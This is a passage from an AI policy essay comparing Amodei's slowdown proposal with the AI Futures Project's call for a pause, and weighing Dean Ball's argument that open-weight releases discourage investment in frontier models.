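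The main disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is over whether to pause frontier AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He prefers to slow down, with laws that block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless their safety has improved to match. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The group wants the United States to pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown.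 If that failed, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

Lifland is right that a domestic slowdown can't provide years of extra time while the lag is measured in months. But his plan depends on China agreeing, and an unsuccessful pause would use up some of the lead that gives the United States bargaining power. Amodei's version loses less if talks fail but provides much less time.

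Either plan would have to cover open developers to last. Tighter chip controls could slow them and would lengthen every figure in the table. A treaty could require them to withhold the weights of models above an agreed level of ability, while still letting them publish weaker models and keep existing ones in use. Small public projects could probably be exempt from the treaty for now, since the largest in the table used about an eightieth of Grok 4's training compute. That exemption would need to be reviewed as methods improved, because the same amount of compute produces a stronger model each year.

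### Whether open weights discourage investment

Dean Ball, who advised the White House before joining OpenAI, has argued that open weights discourage investment in frontier models because a closed developer spends billions on a model and then has only a few months before somebody gives away one nearly as good. By this reasoning, hosts can sell the free model for little more than the cost of running it, which forces the closed developer to cut its price before it has earned its money back.

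An invented example shows when this would happen. A company spends $6 billion on a model that brings in $1.5 billion a month after running costs, until an open model matches it three months later. If all the customers then leave, the company has earned only $4.5 billion and loses $1.5 billion overall. If enough stay to bring in $0.3 billion a month for another year, it makes a profit of $2.1 billion. So the argument depends on how many customers leave, as well as on how soon the open model arrives.

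So far investors don't seem discouraged. Anthropic raised its $81 billion four months after Kimi K3 came out and 15 days after Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. Ball could still be right, because investors might have offered more without open competition, or might change their minds if the lag shrank to a few weeks. Closed developers also take customers from one another. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a new model would soon face a rival even if nobody published weights. An open rival is still harder to compete with on price, because many hosts can sell the same model.

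Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) objects that American rules penalizing open weights would hand leadership in open models to other countries. Such rules also wouldn't restore closed developers' profits abroad. The July letter signed by Microsoft and other companies suggests another reply. It describes open-source software as a shared foundation for the internet and the largest technology companies. Cheap models could likewise support new businesses and increase spending on chips, servers and applications, though that money may go to Nvidia and the cloud companies instead of frontier labs.

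People who want AI development to slow down could accept Ball's argument and draw the opposite conclusion. If open weights make each new frontier model less profitable, developers may train fewer of them without any government having to enforce a limit. But a company with thin profits might cut its safety research, or rush each model out to sell it for longer before an open one catches up.
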